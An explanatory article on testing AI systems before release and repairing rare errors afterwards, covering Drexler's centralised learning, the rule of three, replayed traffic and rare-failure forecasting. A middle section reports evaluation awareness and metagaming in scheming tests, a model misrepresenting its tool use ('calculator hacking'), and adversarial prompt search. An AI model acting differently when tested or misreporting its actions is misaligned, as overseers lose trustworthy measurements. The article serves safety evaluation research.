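# Testing AI systems for routine errors before release and repairing rare errors afterwards under centralised learning

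## What does centralised learning change about testing and repair?

In centralised learning, one developer pools the experience of many copies of an AI system, trains a shared model on it and sends that model back to every copy. Self-driving cars are the usual example. The manufacturer collects recordings from cars on the road, trains new driving software in a data centre and installs it in every car by download, so no car has to learn by itself.

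The owner of a single self-taught machine has to accept whatever it has learned. A developer who trains centrally can test the shared model before anyone relies on it. When one copy fails in an unusual situation that the tests missed, the developer can change the other copies before most of them meet the same situation. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler's technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute, combines these two points. The report has a broader aim, and very little of its roughly 200 pages is about testing.

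### Weights, versions and updates

The behaviour of a modern AI system depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the system turns an input (a camera image, a typed question) into an output. During training, the developer's software runs the model on an example, scores the output and slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the score. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The developer then freezes the weights. A frozen version can steer cars or answer questions for years, and its weights do not change with use. Releasing a version means making it available to users. An update replaces it with another version, which has new weights or changes to the software around them.

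People do not have separate learning and working phases like this, which may be why the separation is easy to overlook. In his talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler pointed out that we call a child intelligent because the child can learn, and an expert intelligent because the expert can solve hard problems. In principle one could switch off the expert's ability to learn and keep the expertise, and developers routinely do this with software. In his summary of Drexler's report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave the example of a developer who trains an agent by trial and error with a learning algorithm called PPO, then runs the agent without PPO. The agent still does what it learned to do.

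All testing of a shared model relies on the copies keeping the same weights, because a test result applies to the particular weights tested. If every car is running those weights next month, the result still applies to every car.

### Learning alone and learning as a fleet

Drexler challenged an assumption he traced back to Turing, that advanced AI agents would learn and act as individuals, much as people do. Under this assumption, each robot starts with some general ability to learn, makes its own mistakes in its own surroundings and improves at its own pace. Using N robots multiplies both the costs and the benefits by N, but each robot still takes as long to learn its job as one robot would.

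If N agents pool their experience, the developer gathers a given quantity of it in 1/N of the time one agent would take. Suppose the developer wants ten million miles of driving and a car covers 12,000 miles a year. One car would need more than eight hundred years. A hundred thousand cars, roughly Drexler's figure for Tesla's yearly output of vehicles with self-driving hardware, would need three days. The cost of training is also spread over the fleet (all deployed copies of one system). A training run that costs $100 million comes to $1,000 a car across a hundred thousand cars and $100 a car across a million. Each further copy of the finished skill only has to be downloaded, whereas every child has to learn arithmetic from the beginning, which Drexler estimated takes millions of person-years annually. He concluded that cars that learned only from their own driving could not compete in performance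 or safety.

The factor of N is an upper limit, though. A hundred thousand cars on the same commuter roads collect a hundred thousand times the mileage of one car, but much less than that multiple of the variety. This matters mainly for uncommon situations, since the developer soon has plenty of examples of common ones. The fleet helps with uncommon situations mainly because its cars are in many places at once.

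Drexler writes in a summary paragraph that centralised learning lets a developer test for "routinely encountered errors" before release and keep updating the software after "rarely-encountered events." He later adds that a large deployment reduces the burden that correctable errors place on each user. If errors are corrected promptly in a deployment of N agents, he argues, the chance of any one agent meeting a given new error is at most 1/N. He does not estimate how large the tests should be, how infrequent an error must be to count as rare, or how quickly it must be corrected.

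If a thousand household robots each learn separately in their own homes, after a month there are a thousand different systems. Testing one shows an inspector how that robot behaves, but only until it next learns something. To vouch for them all, she would need to run a thousand tests and repeat them indefinitely. If one robot pours bleach into a fish tank and its owner corrects it, the other 999 don't learn from the correction.

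If the thousand robots all run the same frozen model, a single test covers them all. The cost of testing, like the cost of training, is spread across the thousand robots, so the developer can afford a far more thorough test than any one owner could. The correction for the fish tank goes to every household. The developer can also keep the fish tank as a test case and run it on each later version, which preserves the lesson even after the people who learned it have left.

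Sharing one model also creates risks. If the model has a flaw, a thousand robots have it, and they fail together when they all meet the condition that triggers it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The rest of the fleet remains exposed during the repair lag, the time between the first occurrence of an error and a working fix in every copy. An update can also break behaviour that was correct before (a regression), in every home at once. Developers therefore often use a staged release, in which a new version goes to a growing share of users with a check at each step. Drexler's advantage remains, but it comes from having one thing to test and one thing to fix, so a developer who tests badly or fixes slowly gets little from it.

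### Routine errors and rare errors

Drexler's "routinely" and "rarely" need definitions, which can be based on exposure and failure rate. Exposure is the amount of use in which an error could occur, measured in miles, hours, queries or tasks. The failure rate, p, is the probability of a given error per unit of exposure. A test with exposure n will produce about np failures, and the whole fleet, with exposure M over a period such as a year, will produce about Mp.

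An error is routine if it is frequent enough to show up in a test of practical size, meaning that np, the expected number of times it occurs in the test, is well above one. It is rare if np is well below one but Mp, the expected number across the fleet, is above one. The test will probably miss a rare error, but the fleet will probably encounter it.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 tasks, and the fleet running it performs a billion tasks a year. An error that occurs once in 200 tasks should appear about fifty times in the test, so the developer will notice it. An error that occurs once in a million tasks has about a 1% chance of appearing in the test, but the fleet will make it about a thousand times a year, or nearly three times a day. If the developer pays for a test of ten million tasks, the same error should appear about ten times and becomes routine, although the model has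 not changed. Whether an error is "rare" in this sense depends on the testing budget as well as the error's frequency, so a developer who can spend more money or time on testing has fewer rare errors.

Some errors are rarer than those in both categories, so rare that even the fleet will probably not encounter them. An error that occurs once in a hundred billion tasks would take this fleet a century to encounter, on average. Neither testing nor updating after the event does much about such errors, and whether they matter depends entirely on how bad they are.

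The calculation also assumes representative testing, in which cases appear in the same proportions as in real use. How often an error occurs depends on the setting as well as the system. Drexler remarks, in making a different point, that children chasing balls are rare on roads and common on playgrounds. A car company that samples ordinary driving could wait a long time to see a child chasing a ball. It could instead stage the situation in an afternoon, but the staged test would not show how often the situation occurs on the road.

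### How often and how bad

Nothing so far concerns harm. A routine error can be trivial or lethal, and so can a rare one. Four invented faults in a self-driving car fill the possibilities:

| | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine** | Brakes too sharply at speed bumps | Fails to give way at one unlit crossing in 200 |
| **Rare** | Misreads a temporary sign and takes a detour | Does not recognise an overturned lorry at motorway speed |

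Under Drexler's division of labour, developers test for routine errors (the top row) before release and repair rare ones (the bottom row) as the fleet reports them. This is sensible for three of the four faults. The developer will find both routine faults before any customer does, will certainly hold the release to fix the fault at unlit crossings, and may well ship with the sharp braking. The unnecessary detour can be repaired after it is first reported, since the first customer affected loses only ten minutes.

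In the lorry example, the developer learns about the fault from a crash. The update may spare every later driver, but it comes too late for the first. How much this counts against repairing rare errors after release depends on how bad the first occurrence can be, and for AI systems more capable than cars it might be very bad. Shah argued that systems in the world of AI services Drexler described will still take high-impact actions, and that a single wrong one could be catastrophic. An error's rarity is therefore not enough to decide whether its repair can wait until after release.

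### What the first readers disputed

Drexler proposed that AI would arrive as a widening collection of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources. Most people who worried about advanced AI in 2019 instead pictured one very capable agent that improves itself and pursues its goals across the world. In Drexler's account, agents would be products of a research and development process guided by humans throughout. Testing, feedback from use and upgrades are ordinary stages of such a process, though quality control was not his main subject. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, who had discussed the ideas with Drexler over several months, summarised this attitude to safety as a series of ongoing adjustments rather than a problem to solve once.

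Ngo was sceptical, partly because he thought commercial pressure would favour AI systems that learn on the job. A system that could pick up new tasks as quickly as people do would be more efficient, he argued, because nobody would have to keep retraining it. Shah had a similar worry about agents that learn or plan while in use, and noted that an agent with access to an external memory might do its planning there, outside the training procedure. If either is right, the copy in use can become different from the copy that passed the test.

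This objection matters most here, and it depends on a technical question that Drexler's example of cars could not settle. The cars he described do not learn individually, but whether more general systems will depends partly on what developers find they can build. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that AI must learn continually in use before it can replace most white-collar work, and that this problem remains unsolved. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses this view in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. If Patel is right, models will stay frozen after release for now, but developers have a strong reason to change that.

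Both reviewers also doubted that a collection of separate services could compete with a single system trained end to end, meaning trained as a whole from raw input to final output. Shah expected structured systems to come first and integrated ones to overtake them as data and computing power grew. Drexler replied that integrated agents look simpler only because an opaque box hides their machinery. This dispute matters less for testing and repair than its prominence suggests, because an end-to-end model is still one set of weights that one developer can test and replace. However, the developer can no longer test the parts separately. Drexler conceded that a system without distinct components may have nothing to separate out for intensive training and testing.

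Shah was still optimistic about repair. In an interview that August, which AI Impacts published as *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he gave an extremely rough estimate of a 90 per cent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those who worry most about the long-run future. His main reason was that AI would probably develop gradually enough for researchers to correct problems as they appeared, and that they would do so. This applies the second half of Drexler's argument, repair after release, to the risk of extinction. It likewise requires an early failure small enough to survive and a developer who acts on it.

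### After large language models

A month after the report came out, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, and the field developed in a direction that Drexler had not foreseen. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but language models turned out to translate, summarise, converse and write code with one general technology. When he returned to his argument in 2023, he thought that the abstract model of AI development had held up quite well, although the technology had diverged far from what he had anticipated. He also granted that general agents now looked easier to achieve than he had supposed. He did not change his position on pooled experience, and he considered a foundation model (a large model that a developer trains on very broad data and then adapts to particular uses) an even broader form of aggregated learning than the one he had described.

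Language models pool experience differently from Tesla's cars. The cars supply the driving from which later versions learn. A language model learns first from text that people wrote for other purposes, before it has any users. What its own copies encounter is added later and makes up a smaller part of what it learns from. So the N-fold speed-up from a working fleet describes language models less well than it describes cars. The part of the argument about testing and repair carries over more easily, because the developer still has one model to examine and can replace it for everyone.

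A general-purpose AI system is harder to test than one built for a single job. A test of driving software has to sample a wide range of roads, weather and other drivers, but the job is always driving. People use a language model for whatever they like, so the developer has to decide what counts as a representative sample of tasks. An error too rare to notice across all those tasks may also be routine for the few people who ask about drug doses.

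## How much testing does it take to rule out routine errors?

To rule out an error that occurs once in 1,000 tasks, a developer has to run about 3,000 tasks without seeing it. Ruling out an error that occurs once in a million tasks takes about three million. The factor of three comes from a calculation whose assumptions often don't hold in tests of language models.

### The rule of three

If an error has probability p on each trial, one trial passes without it with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the test reveals the error at least once is therefore

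1 − (1 − p)^n

For small p, the chance of seeing at least one failure is very nearly 1 − e^(−np), so it depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of failures in the test. The chance is 63% when np is 1, 95% when np is 3, and 99% when np is about 4.6. An error that occurs once in 10,000 tasks therefore has more than one chance in three of not appearing in a test of 10,000 tasks.

Developers usually face the reverse problem, where a test of n trials found no failures and they want to know how large the failure rate p could still be. The usual approach is to solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives the p at which a clean test would have been only 5% likely. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. No failures in n trials therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n, which statisticians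 call the rule of three.

The 95% means that if the true error rate were above 3/n, at least 95% of such tests would reveal a failure. It is not the probability that this particular model's error rate is below the limit, which would also depend on what the developer had reason to believe before the test. One failure in the test raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

A million clean trials therefore leave room for up to three failures per million. That sounds reassuring until one multiplies by the amount of use:

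| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 3 |

The true number may be zero, but the test cannot rule out 3,000 failures a day. Lowering that limit to one a day would take three billion clean trials, as much use as the whole fleet gets in three days. In general, a clean test of n trials is consistent with up to 3M/n failures over M uses by the fleet, so a developer who relied on counting alone would need 3M clean trials to lower the limit to one failure.

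### Aircraft and cars

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, with software whose failure could kill people. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure every ten billion hours. A tester with one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the wait would be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli noted that testers could rarely afford more than ten. Stopping at the first failure would also give a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

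The requirement seems less extreme given the number of aircraft in a fleet. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that if a critical system fails once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

They also calculated how much confidence a failure-free test should give someone who starts with no opinion about the software. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of a further t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand hours without a failure therefore give a 50% chance of another thousand, but only a 9% chance of another ten thousand. To have a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, the software must first run for a billion hours in testing without a failure.

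Fixing errors as they turn up does not solve this problem, because each remaining error takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini gave figures from the testing of a command and control system. After the 40th failure, the estimated mean time to the next one was 289 units of running time. After the 130th, it was 1,054. Between those two failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers had found and removed the frequent faults first, so each later repair made less difference.

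For cars, the best-known calculation is by Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation. They asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a fatal crash to demonstrate that they were at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013 American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. Solving the detection formula for n at 95% confidence gives

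n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This figure is for cars that never have a fatal crash. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars were about as safe as human drivers, about 96 deaths would have to occur before the developer could estimate their fatality rate to within 20%. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

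Injuries are much easier to test for. American drivers caused 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so under the rule of three the test needs only 3.9 million injury-free miles, which the hundred cars could drive in about nine weeks. A test programme that is long enough for injuries can therefore be far too short for deaths.

Developers have other reasons besides mileage to trust a car, but these help less than one might hope. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, argues that developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, and that the useful question is how much safe driving adds to the confidence they already have. This fairly describes how engineers reason, but the post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove. Littlewood and Strigini had earlier worked through a case in which engineers want a 50% chance of a million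 hours without failure but can test for only a thousand. The engineers must essentially believe in the million hours before they start, because a thousand hours of testing is too little evidence to convince anyone who doubts it.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but notes that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

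### Repeating a prompt and trying a new one

Cars have to drive their test miles in real time, but a developer can send a language model thousands of prompts at once. The costs reported in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) come to about 95 cents for 11,250 short responses, including judging by another model. At that price, a million trials would cost less than $100, though larger models and long tasks cost far more. For short answers, the main difficulty is no longer running enough trials but making sure the formula applies to them. The trials have to be independent and cover situations in the same proportions as real use, and a person or an automated check has to recognise failures reliably.

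Independence is complicated because testers can add trials either by using new prompts or by repeating the same ones. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a dangerous request once and comply the next time. Most safety benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts) run each prompt only once or a few times. Broadwater borrowed the idea of stress testing from electronics and gave four models the same 90 prompts on risky subjects up to 100 times each. If a prompt produces a failure 2% of the time, three attempts have a 6% chance of revealing it and 100 attempts have an 87% chance. As expected, every model failed at least once on more of the prompts in the longer test.

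Broadwater also reported that two small models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, scored 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1 with three attempts per prompt, but failed 19.5% and 7.8% of the time with 100. Repetition alone does not explain this gap, because extra attempts at the same settings make an average more precise but should not systematically raise or lower it. Some of the gap comes from the scoring, since the three-attempt test gave half marks to answers that avoided harmful instructions but never clearly refused. Giving the same half marks in the 100-attempt test produces scores of about 0.88 and 0.92, still well below the original ones. The study is therefore good evidence that a few attempts miss intermittent failures, but weak evidence that they inflate a model's average score.

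Testing more prompts is also more likely to reveal an error that depends on the prompt than repeating the same ones. Suppose a model always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the others. A test with 9,000 different prompts has a 59% chance of including a prompt that causes the failure. A test that repeats 90 prompts 100 times each also produces 9,000 responses, but has less than a 1% chance of including one. For this kind of error, n in the rule of three is the number of different prompts. If the developer used the number of responses in the 90-prompt test instead, the calculated limit on the error rate would be a hundred times too low.

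### Deciding what counts as a failure

Developers usually have another language model judge the answers, because nobody can read a million of them. Broadwater used GPT-4o-mini to label 72,620 responses, and a manual review covered 100 of these. The results depended heavily on the definition of failure, and more sampling would not have settled which definition matters to a customer. Gemma gave harmful answers about four times as often as GPT-OSS. The ratio rose to 11.4 when Broadwater also counted answers that did not clearly refuse, then fell to 2.5 when gibberish counted as well, because GPT-OSS produced a good deal of gibberish.

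A judge also makes mistakes. If it catches a fraction s of the real failures, the limit after a clean test rises from 3/n to 3/(sn), so a judge that misses half of them doubles the limit. If it cannot detect a certain kind of failure at all, a clean test of any length gives no information about that kind. A judge that wrongly flags one answer in 1,000 will also produce about 1,000 false alarms in a million trials, and a one-in-a-million error, if it occurred at all, would have to be found among them.

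### Replaying real conversations

The formula also assumes that the tests represent how the system will be used. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Broadwater's prompts came from a benchmark of risky requests, so the estimate that Gemma would fail 19,504 times in 100,000 queries applies only to users whose requests are all of that kind.

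In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described evaluations built from production traffic (what people actually send to ChatGPT). Six months later, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) described a more developed version. The researchers took a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, removed identifying information and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model then wrote the next reply. A grading model checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies was the forecast of how often the new model would misbehave after release. Once the model was released, the researchers ran the same grader on real traffic and compared the results with the forecast.

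OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 for its forecasts across several models in the GPT-5 series, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 7 or 15. For types of forbidden content, the paper also compares the simulation with OpenAI's older method, which used a set of prompts that had caused trouble before. When the rate of a type changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the older method did so in 7.

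For GPT-5.4, however, Williams and colleagues found that the simulation did little better than assuming the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the previous one. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better overall. Where rates had changed considerably, it was closer in 8 of 11 cases. Developers most need to know about such changes before release, but there were few of them. The researchers had also revised the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, though before they looked at how the model had behaved.

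The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest forecasting errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, and fewer to changes in what users asked. A larger sample would not have corrected such errors, because it would only have estimated the wrong rate more precisely.

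The researchers also tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error across models was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent traffic. That is still useful to outside auditors, who cannot see a company's private conversations, but the outdated mixture of requests made the error larger. Even recent traffic has gaps, because it cannot include requests that people will make only once a more capable model is available. OpenAI's sample also left out business customers and conversations with file attachments.

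Sample size also limits what developers can learn from replaying real traffic. Williams and colleagues wanted to detect kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to look for. They assumed that their audit would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. This raises the required np from 3 to about 20. With about 700,000 replies, the smallest rate they could reliably detect was 20/700,000, or 2.86 in 100,000. OpenAI says that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. To learn about errors that rare, developers need methods that extrapolate beyond the sample or deliberately search for failures.

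### When the model recognises a test

Language models can often recognise that a prompt is a test, an ability called evaluation awareness. If a model then behaves differently, the failure rate that the developer measures in tests will not apply to real use.

Williams and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2 could tell evaluations from real use by showing it transcripts of its own work in a separate session and asking it to classify each one. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from six groups of conventional evaluations as tests. It did the same for 5.12% of replayed conversations and 5.38% of real ChatGPT traffic, mostly where users were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The model seemed to recognise the tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py.

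These figures show what GPT-5.2 could recognise when asked directly, not what it noticed while working. To measure the latter, the researchers searched the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. It explicitly mentioned being tested in 26.8% of evaluations for scheming (the hidden pursuit of a model's own aims) and in 0.018% of real traffic. The researchers also looked for "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about how the model is being overseen or graded, and found it in 0.12% of real traffic, 0.84% of one set of difficult questions and 76% of evaluations designed to tempt the model into cheating.

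These rates were published in June 2026 and are for GPT-5.2, so newer models may differ. In a separate count of real traffic, the grader found evaluation awareness in 10.3 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.2 and 2.2 of every 100,000 by GPT-5.4.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This awareness can also make an improvement hard to interpret. OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting, and the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. OpenAI cautioned that the model's awareness of its situation may have affected the result. The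 training could have made o3 more honest in general, or only better at recognising situations that call for honesty, such as tests, and the drop alone doesn't show which.

The rule of three can greatly understate the possible error rate if a model detects that it is being tested. Suppose an error occurs only when the model does not detect a test, and it detects 99% of them. The error could then have appeared in only 10,000 of a million trials. If it appeared in none of them, the upper limit on the error rate in real use is 3 in 10,000, which at a billion uses a day allows up to 300,000 failures a day instead of 3,000. If the model detects every test, the trials set no upper limit.

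Replayed conversations avoid most of this problem because they look like real use, but they are harder to produce when the model acts as well as talks. A coding agent reads files, runs programs and contacts other computers, and a developer cannot safely let an unreleased model do this on live systems. Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the responses of those systems, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They then showed another model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulating model a copy of the original code, records of past responses and read-only access to some live services, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

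## Can rare errors be found or estimated before release?

Before release, a developer can search for an example of a rare error or estimate the error's probability. Tail estimation is a family of methods for estimating the probability of an error too rare to observe by ordinary sampling.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) point out in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that many published safety tests only count failures in an ordinary sample. In one of their examples, OpenAI checked its o1 model's answers to 100,000 synthetic prompts for deception and flagged 0.17% of them. In another, a study of training against scheming reported no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 trials of a different OpenAI model. By the rule of three, 2,800 trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about one in 930.

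### Searching for failures

How often a language model fails in use depends on what people ask it as well as how it answers:

failure rate = sum over all queries of (probability that a user sends the query) × (probability that the model fails on it)

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability that a given query produces the failure the query's elicitation probability. A failure rate of one in a million could come from one query in a million that always produces the failure, or from ordinary queries that each produce it once in a million attempts.

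Adversarial search looks for queries with a high elicitation probability. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) mentions two common approaches. In one, a program uses the model's internal calculations to adjust a string of characters at the end of a prompt until the model complies. In the other, a second language model keeps rewriting a prompt that the first one refuses.

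Neither approach measures how likely a user is to send the prompt. A prompt that causes an error may end in forty characters of gibberish that no user would type. If a search tries 50,000 prompts and 20 of them cause errors, that ratio measures how good the search is, because a better search would give a higher ratio for the same model.

Jones and colleagues object to judging risk by searching for failures, because a search can turn up behaviour too rare to matter in practice. It can also miss behaviour that does matter if it explores the wrong prompts or gets stuck on a mediocre one. So a search that finds nothing doesn't show that the failure is rare.

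How often ordinary users would trigger an error may hardly matter if attackers can exploit it deliberately. An attacker who learns of the gibberish will send it because it works, so one example is reason enough for a repair. But a developer who knows of a hundred ways a model can fail by accident needs to know how often each will happen to decide which to fix first and whether to release the model at all.

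### Forecasting from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, estimated how bad the worst queries would be in a deployment much larger than the test. Their method starts with a sample of queries from the same source as real use. It relies on each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that an answer to that query will be a failure. Testers can use this probability to identify which queries are closer to producing a failure, even when none has produced one.

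The simplest way to measure this probability is to ask the same question many times and count the failures. Calculating the probability of a particular harmful sentence takes less computation because it requires no sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence.

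The forecast then depends on how quickly the highest values rise as the sample grows. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. About one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴, and the worst of the 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000, or 10⁻³. Looking at ten times as many queries has cut the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent will be 2.25 for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1.69 for the worst in 100,000, which are probabilities of about 1 in 180 and 1 in 49. The developer should therefore expect the first 100,000 queries to include one that fails about 2% of the time, even though the worst query in testing had a probability of only 1 in 1,000.

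The pattern comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes, whatever the rest of it looks like. Jones and colleagues assumed the shape called a Gumbel distribution. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

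which rises as p rises. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries with a score above ψ, then at the top end its logarithm is close to a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

The researchers fitted a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only one query in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. The slope a is negative, so the score rises with n. They then converted the score back into a probability to get the forecast.

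The same line helps estimate the chance that at least one of n answers will fail, which is 1 minus the product of (1 − pᵢ) over all the queries, where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. This chance can be high even if no single query is likely to cause a failure. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 50,000, there is an 86% chance of at least one failure.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries asking how to make each one. They measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. They made forecasts from small samples of queries and compared the forecasts with the actual worst query in a larger set.

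Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes tested, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in absolute terms.

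A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, did worse. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the top ten. A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it could lead a developer to release a model that needs more work.

Asking for one exact sentence is artificial, since a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5, probably in part because the probabilities were much larger to begin with. The researchers also forecast whether a business's standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 14 percentage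 points on average in cases where no instructions in the test had made such an answer more likely than not. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what it does with real tools.

All these forecasts assume that future queries will resemble past ones. Jones and colleagues varied the number of queries but not their source. The assumption matters more here than it would for an ordinary average, because ten queries determine the whole forecast. If a new group of users asks more dangerous questions, the top of the distribution can change while the average hardly moves. Real attackers also change their questions in response to the model's answers, but the simulated attackers in these experiments did not.

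The experiments also covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extending the same line a thousand times beyond that range. The researchers expected this to work, but checking it would have required generating millions or billions of queries.

### Importance sampling

A tester who controls the situations a system meets can make the causes of a failure more common, then correct the estimated failure rate to account for the change. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It suits driving simulators, where the tester controls the other traffic. Jones and colleagues list 2018 work on autonomous driving by Uesato and colleagues among the forerunners of their own.

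Suppose a lorry sheds its load in front of a self-driving car on one trip in 100,000, and the car crashes on a tenth of those trips. An ordinary simulation would produce about one crash per million trips. If the tester instead makes the lorry shed its load on half of all simulated trips, 1,000 trips will include about 500 falling loads and about 50 crashes. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million trips to produce that many crashes.

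The simulator has made the falling load 50,000 times too common, so each crash must count for 50,000 times less. Its weight is the real probability of the cause divided by its probability in the simulator:

(1/100,000) ÷ (1/2) = 0.00002

Fifty crashes with this weight in 1,000 trips give an estimate of 50 × 0.00002 ÷ 1,000, which is one in a million, as it should be. In general, if p(y) is the real probability of a case y and q(y) is its probability in the test, the estimate from N trials is

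(1/N) × sum of p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ) over the trials that failed

The tester therefore needs to know p, the real probability of the cause. If lorries shed their loads five times as often as the simulator's designers believed, the estimated crash rate will be a fifth of the real rate, and running more trips won't correct it. Simulators that learn how traffic behaves from recordings have the same problem, because they have little basis for estimating the probability of an event that is missing from the recordings.

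The method can also give a wrong estimate when a failure has several causes. Suppose a deer steps out on one trip in 200,000 and a car running the same software hits it four times out of five, which adds four crashes per million trips. To get more lorries, the tester has moved most of the simulated traffic to motorways, so a deer appears on only one simulated trip in ten million. A run of 1,000 trips will almost certainly contain no deer, so the tester will estimate the crash rate at about one in a million when the true rate is five in a million.

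A deer appears in about one run in 10,000. If the car hits it, that one crash has a weight of 50 and raises the estimate to about 5%. The average over infinitely many runs would be right, but nearly every run gives an estimate about five times too low, even though its results look normal. Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage.

### Making a language model fail more often

With a language model and a fixed prompt, the tester knows p exactly, because the model calculates the probability of each token it writes. Finding a suitable q is harder, because it must be a version of the model that fails often but in the same ways as the original. The weight of an answer is the product of p/q over all its tokens, so small differences build up. If the altered model makes each token of a 50-token answer 10% less likely than the original, that answer's weight is (1/0.9)⁵⁰, or about 194, compared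 with 1 for an answer whose probability has not changed. A single answer with such a large weight can outweigh many others in the estimate.

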